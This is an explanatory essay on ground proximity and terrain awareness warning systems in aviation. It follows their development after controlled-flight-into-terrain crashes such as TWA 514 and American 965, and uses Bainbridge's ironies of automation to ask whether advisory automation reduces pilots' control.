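# Automation that widened operator control: terrain warning systems and what they show

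## Why sound aircraft were flown into the ground

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a working aircraft, under the control of a fit and qualified crew, unintentionally hits the ground, water or an obstacle. The pilots do not know that the ground is there, or they find out seconds too late. Since the 1970s airliners have carried a computer that warns the crew when this is about to happen, and such crashes have become rare. The computer sounds an alarm but does not operate the controls, which makes it a useful case for examining whether more capable automation must leave the people who work with it with less control.

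Most of these accidents happen during descent and approach. Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, describes a Dutch study of 156 of them between 1988 and 1994. About 70 percent occurred in those phases, and the fatality rate was 91 percent.

Estimates of how common these crashes were before the warnings differ by a factor of between four and five. *Don Bateman* (2023), Flight Safety Australia's obituary of the engineer behind the first warning system, puts the rate for scheduled airlines in the 1960s at 1.5 crashes per million departures. *Boeing 727-231*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a starting rate of one in every three million flights. The FAA doesn't say which period or fleet its figure covers, so there is no good way to reconcile the two. CFIT's rank among the causes of accidents is less in doubt. The FAA calls it the dominant factor in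 transport accidents of the time, and Porter and Loomis (1981), in the NASA study *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, wrote of a "dramatic series" of fatal accidents in the early 1970s.

In September 1971, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 727 flew into a mountainside 18.5 miles short of Juneau, almost exactly on the correct inbound course, killing all 111 people aboard. Misleading navigational information had led the crew to descend too early, and investigators never found its source. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice the autopilot disengage. The aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the Everglades on a clear night. Wiener and Curry (1980) note in *Flight-Deck Automation* that an altitude chime had sounded in the cockpit and that a radar operator who could see the descent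 had radioed an ambiguous inquiry.

### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines flight 514, a Boeing 727 with 92 people aboard, was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds stopped landings there. The captain diverted to Dulles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, describes what followed in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

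The flight was at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport, when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude restriction. The captain took 1,800 feet as the minimum altitude, and the first officer, who was flying, started down at once. But 1,800 feet was safe only closer to the airport. The minimum was 3,400 feet until the aircraft passed Round Hill, a navigation point about 18 miles from the airport, and the aircraft would reach Mount Weather before Round Hill. The captain noticed the 3,400 on the chart during the descent. After discussing it with the crew, he decided that it did not apply because they were not on that route segment.

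The aircraft had a radio altimeter, which measures height above the surface directly below by timing a reflected radio signal. Its horn sounded at 500 feet above the ground, seven seconds before impact. The captain called for power, and the horn sounded again at 100 feet, about one second before impact. The 727 hit the western slope at an elevation of about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, and nobody survived. The board thought the crew probably could not have reacted faster.

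The crew believed that a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were past all the obstacles, while the controller believed that the flight was navigating for itself and was therefore responsible for staying clear of the ground. The board traced the confusion to the spread of radar. Before radar, only the pilot had to know where the aircraft was relative to the terrain. Afterwards, controllers used their own minimum altitudes, which pilots could not see, and often sent aircraft below the minimums on the pilots' charts. Pilots testified that they had grown used to this and often did not know exactly where they were relative to the high ground.

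Another airliner crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. They descended to 1,800 feet in the same area, landed without incident, and realized only afterwards what they had done. But half an hour before the crash, a third crew with a similar clearance asked the controller for the minimum altitude at their position, and landed safely.

The accident led the government to require warning equipment on airliners and to set up a confidential reporting system for near misses. Porter and Loomis later reviewed 258 of the system's reports about terrain. Human error was a cause in 64 percent of the incidents that involved some threat of hitting terrain. Controllers made roughly two-thirds of the errors, most often by giving a heading that took the aircraft below the minimum altitude for radar guidance. People chose whether to file these reports, so the percentages are a poor guide to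 how often each error happened. They do fit the view in human factors researcher Earl Wiener's 1977 paper, *Controlled Flight into Terrain Accidents*, that a complicated air traffic system was inducing errors in the people who worked in it.

### Authority and effective control

The captain of flight 514 wanted to land at Dulles and had the authority and the means to get there safely, but he flew into a mountain. Federal rules made him the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, and investigators found no sign that the engines or flight controls had malfunctioned. He could have stopped the descent at any point in the minutes before the crash, and the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if he had stayed at the charted altitude.

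"Control" has two meanings here. Authority is the right and physical means to decide what the aircraft does. Effective control is how reliably the operator can achieve the outcome he or she wants with the information, time and actions available. The captain of flight 514 kept his authority to the end, but his effective control was already poor when he started down because he did not know where the ground was. When the horn sounded, he had no time left to use the warning.

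The chart was in the cockpit, though, and he had read the right number off it. The NTSB held that it should have shown him that 1,800 feet was unsafe. The Eastern crew also had information, from their chime. But for a crew to act on information, it has to reach them as a fact about their own aircraft, early enough to matter, and in a form that is hard to explain away.

Radar gave controllers a far better view of traffic without taking authority from pilots. FAA witnesses told the inquiry that the pilot still had the ultimate responsibility for staying clear of terrain. Yet pilots became less aware of the terrain below them. This is fair evidence for the view that technology erodes human control, even though no machine took control of an aircraft.

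### The case for expecting less control

The bluntest version of that expectation is the claim that control is zero-sum, so human operators lose whatever control a machine gains. This claim follows naturally from the Fitts list, a method engineers used for decades to design systems by giving each task to the person or the machine, depending on which does it better. Moving a task to the machine's column removes it from the person's.

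Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of the flight deck when Wiener and Curry wrote. They doubted that automating more functions always made the whole system safer, though they were not hostile to automation, and they suspected that cockpits might already have more of it than was best. One of their cases was a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, leaving Los Angeles. When an engine loses power, an automatic device is supposed to turn its propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly so that the crew will not hurry and shut down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

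In another case, a false stall warning led the crew of a DC-9 to abandon a takeoff at about 150 knots, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Wiener and Curry wondered what would have happened if a computer had made that choice, and observed that the decision would have been in the hands of "some distant software designer". The zero-sum worry seems most persuasive here. The control that a pilot gives up goes less to the machine than to whoever wrote its rules, perhaps years before and without sight of the runway.

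Wiener and Curry also heard from airline trainers that pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment were losing manual skill. One training manager wrote that good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 had become passive by the time they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and that the airline had doubled part of their training. This evidence is anecdotal, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost skill. Some pilots were already switching the autopilot off to stay in practice.

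*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) turned these scattered complaints into an argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aviation. She argued that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which in practice are watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

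Taking over is hard for a person who has stopped doing the job. Physical skills, especially timing, decay without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect like a novice. Unused knowledge becomes slow to retrieve. Operators also need a running sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. An operator called in suddenly lacks this sense. Because something has already gone wrong by then, the job also requires more skill than usual from someone who is out of practice.

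Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments since 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also have no sound basis for overruling a computer that designers installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

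Bainbridge's argument differs from the zero-sum claim because in the plants she describes, control can disappear rather than move from one party to another. When the machine can no longer handle the process, the operator still has full authority and responsibility, but nobody in the room can steady it. More recently, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) has extended her reasoning beyond automation to training and procedures. The paper argues that designers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of their remedies would work without it. The crew who queried their clearance half an hour before flight 514 are a fair example of such variation.

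Her argument, however, applies only to machines that take over a task, a limit she noted herself. She drew the opposite lesson about noticing rare events quickly. People cannot do this unaided, she argued, so they must have automatic help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Pilots descending through cloud face this kind of problem.

### Inform, instruct, act

Whether Bainbridge's ironies apply to a machine depends a good deal on what the machine does. It can inform, by giving a person a fact to interpret, as the radio altimeter horn did on flight 514. It can instruct, by naming the action to take, such as "pull up". Or it can act, by moving the controls itself, as an autopilot does and as the device on the Nord 262 did. A system that only informs or instructs is advisory and human-actuated, because a person takes the physical action.

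Informing operators is the mildest of these, but it can add to their work. Bainbridge cites one study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

She was more critical of computers that give instructions. If the operator merely carries out the computer's orders, she argued, he is only a connecting part, and a more reliable part could do the same job. People following advice also react more slowly than people carrying out a sequence they have worked out themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. This objection is awkward for any device that orders a pilot to "pull up", because it raises the question of why, if the order is right, the machine shouldn't carry it out itself.

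Bainbridge held that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. Her example was a nuclear reactor, expressly not an aircraft. In slower failures, she argued, a person could gain time with a response practised on a simulator until it was second nature. The last seven seconds of flight 514 seem closer to her reactor example. A warning that leaves the action to the pilot is useful only if it comes early enough to give the pilot as much time as a slower failure would.

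Don Bateman, a Canadian electrical engineer, had been working on that problem since the 1960s. Aviation Week's *C. Donald Bateman* dates his first ground proximity warning system to 1969, when he was a young engineer at United Control, which later became part of Honeywell. His device used the radio altimeter that many airliners already carried, and it left the pilot to make the climb.

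## The first ground proximity warnings and their limits

The horn on flight 514 sounded at fixed heights, so the crew had less time to respond the faster the aircraft neared the ground. Bateman's ground proximity warning system (GPWS) also took account of how quickly the height was changing and whether the aircraft was set up to land. It could therefore sound at more than 2,000 feet in a steep descent and stay quiet at 200 feet on a normal approach.

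### From a height reading to an alarm

The computer uses successive radio altimeter readings to calculate the closure rate, which is how fast the aircraft's height above the ground is shrinking. Barometric instruments, which sense air pressure, measure the aircraft's rate of descent. The two rates match over flat ground but differ over a slope. An aircraft flying level toward a hillside is not descending, yet its closure rate may be thousands of feet per minute.

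The computer also receives the positions of the landing gear and the flaps, the wing panels that pilots extend for slow flight. If the runway has an instrument landing system, the computer receives its glideslope signal, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path.

Throughout the flight, the computer compares these readings with stored limits. Each limit can be drawn as a line on a graph of height against another reading, such as rate of descent. When the aircraft crosses the line, a light comes on and a voice sounds in the cockpit. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1974), a circular on the performance the agency would accept, describes an alert of two "whoop" tones followed by "pull up" or "terrain". Each cycle takes about 1.4 seconds and repeats until the danger is over. The FAA also let manufacturers provide a guarded switch so that crews could turn the warning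 off in planned abnormal or emergency conditions.

### The five modes

Engineers call each set of limits a mode. The FAA required the first four in 1974, and some airlines had already installed a fifth. Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) covers later equipment that kept all five and refined their limits.

Mode 1 warns of a high rate of descent close to the ground. It works below 2,450 feet in any gear and flap position, according to *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a US Army aircraft manual. Under the FAA's original curve, an aircraft descending at 4,900 feet per minute triggered the warning at that height, and slower descents triggered it lower. Later units have an outer and an inner limit. They sound "sink rate" when the aircraft crosses the outer limit, repeat it each time the aircraft loses another fifth of its height, and sound a continuous "pull up" once it crosses the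 inner limit.

Suppose an airliner is descending over flat ground at 4,900 feet per minute, six or seven times the usual rate on final approach. No warning sounds at 3,500 feet. The 1974 warning begins thirteen seconds later, at 2,450 feet, 30 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft loses about 410 feet. If the pilot then pulls hard enough to raise the lift on the wings by a quarter, the aircraft levels off after ten more seconds and about 415 more feet, a little above 1,600 feet. A pilot who hesitates for 25 seconds hits the ground. The pilot still has much more time than the seven seconds on flight 514, and the situation is closer to the slower failures in which Bainbridge thought a practised human response could work.

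Mode 2 responds to the closure rate, so it can warn the crew of an aircraft flying level toward rising ground. At 240 knots, a hillside that rises one foot in every ten gives a closure rate of about 2,400 feet per minute. The first alert is "terrain, terrain", and "pull up" follows if the aircraft goes further inside the limit. The top of the limit rises as airspeed increases from 220 to 310 knots, so a faster aircraft gets its alert at a greater height. Honeywell later lowered the top to 1,250 feet, and then to 950, for aircraft with a working terrain map, because the map gives better protection and the lower limit causes fewer unnecessary alerts.

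Mode 3 covers the climb just after takeoff or after a missed approach, when the crew has abandoned a landing. If the aircraft loses height during this climb, the alert is "don't sink". The FAA's version applied until the aircraft had 700 feet of terrain clearance.

Mode 4 warns when an aircraft is too low for its configuration, even if neither its height nor the terrain is changing quickly. With gear and flaps up, the limit is 500 feet at 190 knots and rises steadily to 1,000 feet at 250 knots, and the alert is "too low, terrain". Below 500 feet and 190 knots, the more likely mistake is landing with the wheels up, so the alert becomes "too low, gear". With the gear down but the flaps not set, the alert on most aircraft is "too low, flaps" below 245 feet and 159 knots. After takeoff, another version of the mode sets a floor at three-quarters of the aircraft's average height over the previous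 15 seconds, to warn of ground that rises too gently to trigger mode 2.

Mode 5 warns the crew when the aircraft drops below the glideslope, a deviation the cockpit display marks in dots. At 1.3 dots low and under 1,000 feet, the crew hears "glideslope" at half volume, and the word repeats faster as the deviation grows. At two dots low and under 300 feet, it gets louder and repeats every three seconds.

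All these limits are compromises, because a crew that hears too many needless alarms will stop believing them. The FAA required manufacturers to test for unwanted warnings, including those that occur when one aircraft passes over another and its radio altimeter measures the distance to the lower aircraft instead of the ground. Aircraft circling in a holding pattern may be only 1,000 feet apart. Honeywell therefore lowered the mode 4 limit from 1,000 feet to 800 if the height reading changes suddenly while an aircraft is flying faster than 250 knots with its gear and flaps up. This removes 200 feet of protection in that situation, which seems reasonable at cruising altitude, but the same kind of compromise had more serious drawbacks near a runway.

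### Which aircraft had to carry it

The FAA published its first GPWS rule on 18 December 1974, seventeen days after the crash of flight 514. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), a later rule, describes how the requirement spread. The 1974 rule required all airlines flying large turbine-powered aircraft, and charter and commuter operators flying large jets, to install the equipment by December 1975.

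In 1978 the agency extended the requirement to smaller charter and commuter jets with ten or more passenger seats. Their operators could instead choose a simpler advisory device that called out heights whether or not there was danger. Turboprops, which drive propellers with turbine engines, remained exempt because they were generally thought to respond quickly enough for a crew to recover from a lapse in watching the altitude.

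Later studies, including some by the NTSB, undermined both decisions. They found that GPWS could have prevented many of the turboprop accidents. They also found it superior to the callout device because it sounded only when necessary, gave the most warning time with few unwanted alarms, and issued commands. The comparison is useful evidence on whether a machine should inform or instruct, because the callout device gave pilots correct heights but left them to notice which one mattered.

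In March 1992 the FAA required GPWS on all charter and commuter turbine aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. Eleven weeks earlier, a Beechcraft 1900C commuter turboprop approaching Saranac Lake, New York, had descended far below the glideslope and hit a hill in cloud at night, killing two of the four people aboard. Phillips (1999), in *Investigation of Controlled Flight into Terrain*, a study of 13 such accidents for the FAA, notes that the pilot received no warning because the aircraft carried no GPWS. Mode 5 of GPWS was designed to warn pilots when they descended too far below the glideslope.

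The 1992 rule still left out private and corporate flights. A Beechjet had hit a mountain near Rome, Georgia, in December 1991, killing nine people, and a Learjet crashed south of Dulles in June 1994, killing twelve. Neither operator had to install a GPWS.

### No view ahead, and silence on approach

Even on aircraft that carried it, the equipment had two weaknesses that an attentive crew could not remove. The first was that the radio altimeter measures only the distance straight down, so the computer has to infer the terrain ahead from the ground the aircraft has just passed over. This works well when the ground rises gradually, but the inference comes late when it rises steeply.

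Eastern Airlines flight 980, a Boeing 727 that hit Mount Illimani in Bolivia on New Year's Day 1985, illustrates how late a warning based on a radio altimeter could come. In Phillips's reconstruction of its likely path, the aircraft was nearly 7,800 feet above the ground about three nautical miles before impact, and still more than 2,700 feet above it one mile before. The gap closed mainly because the ground rose, since the aircraft was barely descending. At 300 knots, the last mile would have taken only 12 or 13 seconds. A radio altimeter could have measured these heights correctly without giving the crew any sign of the mountain until the last moments.

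A lower ridge can have the same effect when the aircraft is already close to the ground. In November 1992, American Airlines flight 1572 was approaching Bradley airport in Connecticut in a storm. Its altimeters read too high because the crew had not set them to the current air pressure. The GPWS sounded "sink rate" four seconds before the aircraft struck trees on a ridge, and "pull up" only as it hit them. The crew reached the airport with damaged engines, and one passenger suffered minor injuries.

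The other weakness was deliberate. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so the designers suppressed or softened several alerts once the gear and flaps were set for landing. Mode 4 then no longer applies. Mode 2 becomes less sensitive, and below 700 feet its alert is "terrain" instead of "pull up", as *TM 1-1510-225-10* describes. Mode 1 still works, but it warns only of a fast descent, and mode 5 needs a glideslope.

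Many runways had no glideslope, so crews flew a nonprecision approach, in which radio aids show whether the aircraft is left or right of course but not whether it is too high or too low. They had to descend in steps, using the altimeter and the chart. Phillips points out that an aircraft descending steadily on such an approach, with its gear and flaps down, could reach the ground away from the runway without setting off any alert. The system gave no warning in the phase of flight where most of these accidents happened, and on the approaches that gave pilots the least help with height.

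### What the NTSB found wrong with "pull up"

By 1992 the NTSB was satisfied that GPWS had reduced the number of crashes. But crews were still flying into the ground with the warning sounding, and the board thought this was partly because of the equipment. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992), a letter to the head of the FAA, complained that the minimum standards had not changed in more than 15 years. Manufacturers had improved their products a good deal since then, but many airliners still carried equipment that met only the old minimum. The board used three accidents to show how much difference better equipment could make.

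On 8 May 1978, National Airlines flight 193, a Boeing 727, was approaching Pensacola, Florida, when its ground proximity warning system sounded "pull up". The captain and first officer thought they had triggered it by descending too fast, so the captain reduced the rate of descent. But the aircraft was about to reach the water, and it came down in Escambia Bay, short of the runway. Three passengers drowned.

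The crew had heard the alarm and acted on it. Early units used the same words for an excessive descent rate, rising terrain, a descent after takeoff and insufficient clearance. Slowing the descent is a sensible response to the first of these. The pilots heard what to do but not why, so they assumed a reason and chose a weaker response that fit it.

A year later the NTSB asked the FAA to require messages that identified the cause, such as "sink rate" or "terrain". At least one manufacturer already sold a system that did this. The FAA took until 1987 to refuse, saying the existing rules were adequate "when proper procedures are followed". That argument is partly right, since a crew that climbs at every "pull up" doesn't need to know why. But a pilot who already has a harmless explanation in mind is the least likely to follow the procedure, and a more specific message makes that explanation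 harder to believe.

The second accident killed 144 people. On 8 February 1989, Independent Air flight 1851, a chartered Boeing 707 flying from Italy to the Dominican Republic, was descending to refuel on Santa Maria in the Azores. Its early-model GPWS sounded "pull up" six and a half seconds before the aircraft hit a ridge. The crew apparently did not react at once, and the aircraft was about 100 feet too low to clear the crest.

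The board believed that alternating "terrain" with "pull up" would have prompted the crew to act immediately and might have prevented the crash. That was a judgment about what people would have done, made before the Portuguese investigators published their final report. The benefit of an earlier warning is easier to assess, and it is the strongest case for any improvement in the letter. Newer units included airspeed in the calculation, and the board estimated from the flight path and the terrain that one of these could have started warning as much as 28 seconds before impact. The crew could then have had roughly four times as long to climb 100 feet, with no change in who flew the aircraft or how they were meant to respond to the alarm.

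The crew of Markair flight 3087 received no ground proximity warning before their Boeing 737 hit the ground about eight miles from the runway at Unalakleet, Alaska, on 2 June 1990. They were flying there to pick up passengers, and only the four crew members were aboard. All four were injured, and the aircraft was beyond repair. The aircraft was on a nonprecision approach and in landing configuration. Its early-model GPWS gave no warning because there was no glideslope and the other alerts were suppressed.

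Newer equipment could call out selected heights once each on such an approach. The NTSB calculated that the Markair crew would have heard "five hundred" about 13 seconds before impact and "minimums" at 360 feet, about 8 seconds before impact. Both callouts would have come far too early in the approach, while the aircraft was still in cloud. The board said only that the accident might not have happened if the pilots had interpreted the callouts quickly enough, and it warned airlines against letting crews rely on radio height alone over uneven ground.

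The crash of Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 approaching Guam in August 1997, seems to justify that caution. The glideslope transmitter was out of service, so mode 5 could not work, but the aircraft had the newer callouts. Phillips describes the crew hearing "one thousand" as they began the landing checklist, while the captain was still asking whether the glideslope was working. The aircraft kept descending and hit a hill 3.7 miles short of the runway, killing more than 220 people. The callout was accurate, but crews normally hear it before landing, and this crew had to work out for themselves that it had come in the wrong place.

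The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked for warnings that included a spoken reason, warning timing that accounted for airspeed, and height callouts on nonprecision approaches, and it wanted airlines to update aircraft already in service to match. It also wanted aircraft that could track their own position to carry a list of the world's suitable airports, so that the computer could warn the crew if they descended low anywhere else. The board already foresaw a system with a terrain map of the whole world, but considered the storage and processing a complex undertaking.

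### American Airlines flight 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, three and a half years after the letter, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending toward Cali, Colombia, which lies in a long valley between two mountain ridges. The crew responded to the "pull up" warning almost exactly as its designers would have wanted, but the aircraft crashed. Phillips describes the accident in detail.

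The crew had expected to fly past the airport and turn back to land toward the north. Because the wind was calm, the controller offered them a straight-in approach from the north. They accepted, although it meant they had to descend quickly. The captain extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft and steepen its descent. The controller had no radar and was relying on the pilots to report their position, beginning at a radio beacon called Tulua.

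The crew asked to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The captain entered "R" into the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along a programmed route. The computer listed the twelve nearest beacons whose call signs began with that letter, and he chose the top one without checking its position. Rozo was not on the list, and he had selected Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 nautical miles away. The aircraft began a turn of roughly 90 degrees, east toward the mountains.

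The pilots did not notice for about 45 seconds, then took about another 45 to correct the course. Tulua had disappeared from their display when they selected the new destination, so they did not realize they had passed it. The controller asked for their distance from Cali, and their answer put them beyond Tulua, but his English was apparently not good enough to question them in detail. "Where are we?" the captain asked. The first officer disengaged the computer and turned back to the right. By then the aircraft had left the valley, and it had been descending the whole time.

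Bainbridge's worry fits this case well, because an automatic system carried out a wrong instruction and the crew had to take over without a clear idea of their position. The first officer could take back the controls in a moment, but locating the mountains took longer.

The GPWS gave no warning at first because the ground was too far below. As the aircraft came about three miles closer to the Cali beacon, its height above the terrain fell from more than 10,000 feet to 2,600. It had descended only about 4,500 feet, and rising ground accounted for the rest. Then the alarm sounded "terrain, terrain", followed quickly by "pull up".

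The crew immediately raised the nose and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes were still extended and reduced the rate of climb. Eleven seconds after the first alert, the aircraft hit San José mountain at about 8,960 feet. The crash killed 159 people, and four passengers survived.

The FAA attributes the failure of the GPWS to a warning that came too late for the crew to avoid the mountain. Phillips's account supports that explanation, but the speed brakes complicate it. A pilot who hears "pull up" has to know what else to undo. This crew had extended the brakes several minutes earlier, before a navigational crisis, and the command included no reminder to retract them. With only eleven seconds of warning, their climb depended on remembering to do so. With a longer warning, they might have noticed the brakes or cleared the ridge with them still out.

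The mountain's position was fixed, and the navigation equipment could have supplied the aircraft's position throughout the turn. After the investigation, the NTSB recommended that the FAA examine a new type of warning system that compared an aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, and require it on all transport aircraft if it proved effective.

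## Warnings that look ahead using a terrain map

In 1996, within about a year of the American 965 crash, Honeywell introduced a warning system with a stored terrain map, called the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS). Honeywell Aerospace's *EGPWS continues to evolve after 30 years* credits Bateman with inventing both this system and the original one. Other manufacturers then built their own versions, and the general term for all of them is terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS).

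A TAWS keeps the five GPWS modes and adds a terrain map. The computer finds the aircraft's position, looks up the height of the ground ahead, and calculates whether the aircraft is on course to hit it. It no longer has to infer the terrain ahead from the ground the aircraft has just crossed.

### From position to alarm

The computer gets the aircraft's position, direction and ground speed from the flight management computer or a GPS receiver. A pressure altimeter reads wrong if the crew sets it incorrectly or the air is very cold, so Honeywell's computer blends GPS height, pressure altitude and radio altimeter readings. It gives the more accurate estimates more weight and discards any that are too far from the GPS height. Honeywell calls the result geometric altitude. It should have been closer to the true altitude than the readings from the wrongly set altimeters on American 1572.

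The computer then looks up the surroundings in a database. In 2011 Honeywell's database had four parts. The first held terrain for the whole world, on a finer grid near airports. The second listed man-made obstacles at least 100 feet tall in North America and parts of Europe and the Caribbean. The third listed runways at least 3,500 feet long. The fourth covered airports where unusual terrain or procedures had caused needless or missing alerts, so that the computer could adjust its limits there.

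Next, the computer projects two strips of airspace, which Honeywell calls ribbons, along the aircraft's path. Each ribbon is a quarter of a nautical mile wide at the aircraft and spreads by three degrees on either side, so it is about three-quarters of a mile wide five miles ahead. It spreads further if the aircraft is turning. Seen from the side, each ribbon slopes down from the aircraft, runs forward and then angles up. To avoid setting off an alarm on every landing, the computer adjusts how far down the ribbons reach based on the aircraft's height relative to the runway, and how far forward based on its speed and distance to the runway.

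If the mapped terrain enters the caution ribbon, typically 60 seconds before the conflict, a light comes on and the crew hears "caution, terrain". The caution repeats every seven seconds. If the terrain enters the warning ribbon, typically at 30 seconds, the crew hears "terrain, terrain, pull up", with "pull up" then repeating continuously. Obstacles have their own versions of both messages. At about 300 knots and above, later software gives the warning 60 seconds ahead too, up to a limit of eight nautical miles, which an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers in a minute.

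Near an airport, the computer also applies a terrain clearance floor, a minimum height that depends on the distance to the nearest runway. The floor is 700 feet above the ground at 15 nautical miles and beyond. It drops to 400 feet at 12 miles, stays there until 4 miles, and then slopes down toward the runway. An aircraft that descends through the floor sets off a "too low, terrain" alert, even with its gear and flaps set for landing.

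Markair flight 3087 had no such protection. It hit the ground about eight miles out, where the floor is 400 feet. Based on the NTSB's timings, the alert would have sounded nine or ten seconds before impact. That is slightly later than the "five hundred" callout the board wanted, but the alert, unlike the callout, should sound only when something is wrong.

Some airports stand well above the surrounding land, so an aircraft approaching one can be high above the ground below it but still lower than the runway. Honeywell later added a second warning floor for this case, based on height above the runway instead of height above the ground.

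If the computer loses a usable position, it shows the crew that the terrain functions are unavailable. The crew can also turn these functions off with a switch. In both cases the ribbons, floors and map display stop working, but the five older modes continue.

### The terrain display

The map also shows the crew the terrain before any alarm sounds. On Honeywell's standard display, red marks ground more than 2,000 feet above the aircraft. Yellow marks ground from 2,000 feet above it to 500 feet below, or 250 feet below with the gear down. The yellow band extends below the aircraft to allow for errors in the height data. Green marks ground from the bottom of the yellow band to 2,000 feet below the aircraft, and lower ground is black. Magenta marks areas where the database has no terrain data. When an alert sounds, the terrain that caused it turns solid yellow for a caution or solid red for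 a warning. In a fast descent, the computer shifts the colour boundaries to match the height the aircraft will reach in about 30 seconds.

Phillips thought that crews would use this display to see high ground minutes in advance and fly around it, so that the system would no longer be only a last-ditch warning. That depends on a pilot selecting the display, which on many aircraft shares a screen with the weather radar. Neither pilot had selected it before 65 percent of terrain alerts, and both had selected it before only 2 percent, according to *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), a guide from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body.

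These figures probably understate how often crews used the display. They include only flights on which an alert sounded, so they leave out any crew that saw a mountain on the screen and avoided it. Still, IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, a plan for reducing these accidents, recommends that airlines have at least one pilot select the display when climbing or descending below the minimum safe altitude. Some aircraft show the display automatically when an alert sounds.

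### One minute from Mount Illimani

The crash of Eastern flight 980 in 1985 suggests how much warning time a terrain map can add. Phillips tabulated the heights of the aircraft and the ground beneath it over the last seven nautical miles before it hit Mount Illimani.

Phillips reconstructed the flight path without the flight recorders. An expedition had reached the wreckage but turned back without them because of bad weather and altitude sickness. The crew had reported passing a navigation point 55 nautical miles from La Paz at 25,000 feet, and a controller then cleared them to descend to 18,000. Investigators thought the crew might have left the airway to avoid weather. Phillips worked out the most likely track and filled gaps in the altitudes with straight lines. He gives no speed for the approach to the mountain, so the calculation below assumes 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute.

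One minute before impact, the aircraft was at about 19,880 feet and the ground directly below it was at about 9,420 feet, too far away for a radio altimeter with a range of 2,500 feet to detect. The altimeter would first have detected the ground about 11 seconds before the crash, less than a mile from the impact point. A TAWS with accurate data would have given its caution about 60 seconds before the crash.

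The impact point was at 19,600 feet, but the crew would have had to clear 21,000 feet because the ground kept rising along the same track for another three-quarters of a mile. The table shows the steady climb needed to reach that height in time if the pilot takes five seconds to react. These figures include no margin above the rock and no time for the aircraft to respond.

| First sign of danger | Time before impact | Height above the ground directly below | Climb rate needed |
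|---|---|---|---|
| TAWS caution | 60 seconds | about 10,450 feet | about 1,100 feet per minute |
| TAWS warning | 30 seconds | about 7,000 feet | about 2,300 feet per minute |
| Radio altimeter first detects ground | 11 seconds | 2,500 feet | about 5,600 feet per minute |

An airliner near 20,000 feet can briefly trade speed for height, but it can't sustain a climb of 5,600 feet per minute. A climb of 1,100 feet per minute is much gentler. The last row also makes the older equipment look better than it is, because a GPWS alarm may sound some time after the radio altimeter first detects the ground.

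On a terrain display set to a long enough range, the summit would have appeared yellow throughout the stretch that Phillips tabulated, nearly a minute and a half at the assumed speed. If the crew had seen it and turned away, they would not have needed to climb.

### The American rule of 2000

On 29 March 2000 the FAA published a rule requiring TAWS on American turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats. The rule took effect a year later and included private and corporate aircraft, which the agency had left out in 1992. Two studies for the agency had suggested that the new equipment could prevent nearly all the accidents they examined.

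The rule created two classes of equipment. Class A is for airlines, and for charter and commuter aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. It must include all the GPWS functions and a terrain display. Class B is for private and corporate aircraft with six or more seats, and for charter aircraft with six to nine. It is cheaper because it omits several functions. *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, lists what each class must do. Both look ahead and warn of fast descents, descents too far below the normal approach path, and height lost after takeoff. Only Class A must also warn of a high closure rate, of ground too close when the aircraft is not set up to land, and of a descent below the glideslope.

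The FAA received more than 200 comments before it settled the rule. About half came from people in parachuting, who argued that they flew by day, in good weather and close to home. The agency agreed and exempted parachuting flights within 50 miles of the home airport, along with crop spraying and firefighting. Business aviation groups also asked for exemptions, citing their safety record. The FAA refused, partly because 33 of the 44 accidents in its study of private and corporate flying involved turboprops, which it had once thought responsive enough to do without a warning. Federal Express asked for cargo aircraft to be exempt, but the agency kept the requirement for all airline operations, whether or not they carried passengers.

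### What sets off the alerts

The look-ahead function is useful only if the computer has the right position and the right map. IATA's 2019 guide includes Honeywell's breakdown of what caused look-ahead and clearance floor alerts in Honeywell units. Honeywell took the data from the units' memories, which covered more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. IATA did not check the analysis independently.

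| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Destination runway missing from the database | 44% |
| Navigation map shift | 13% |
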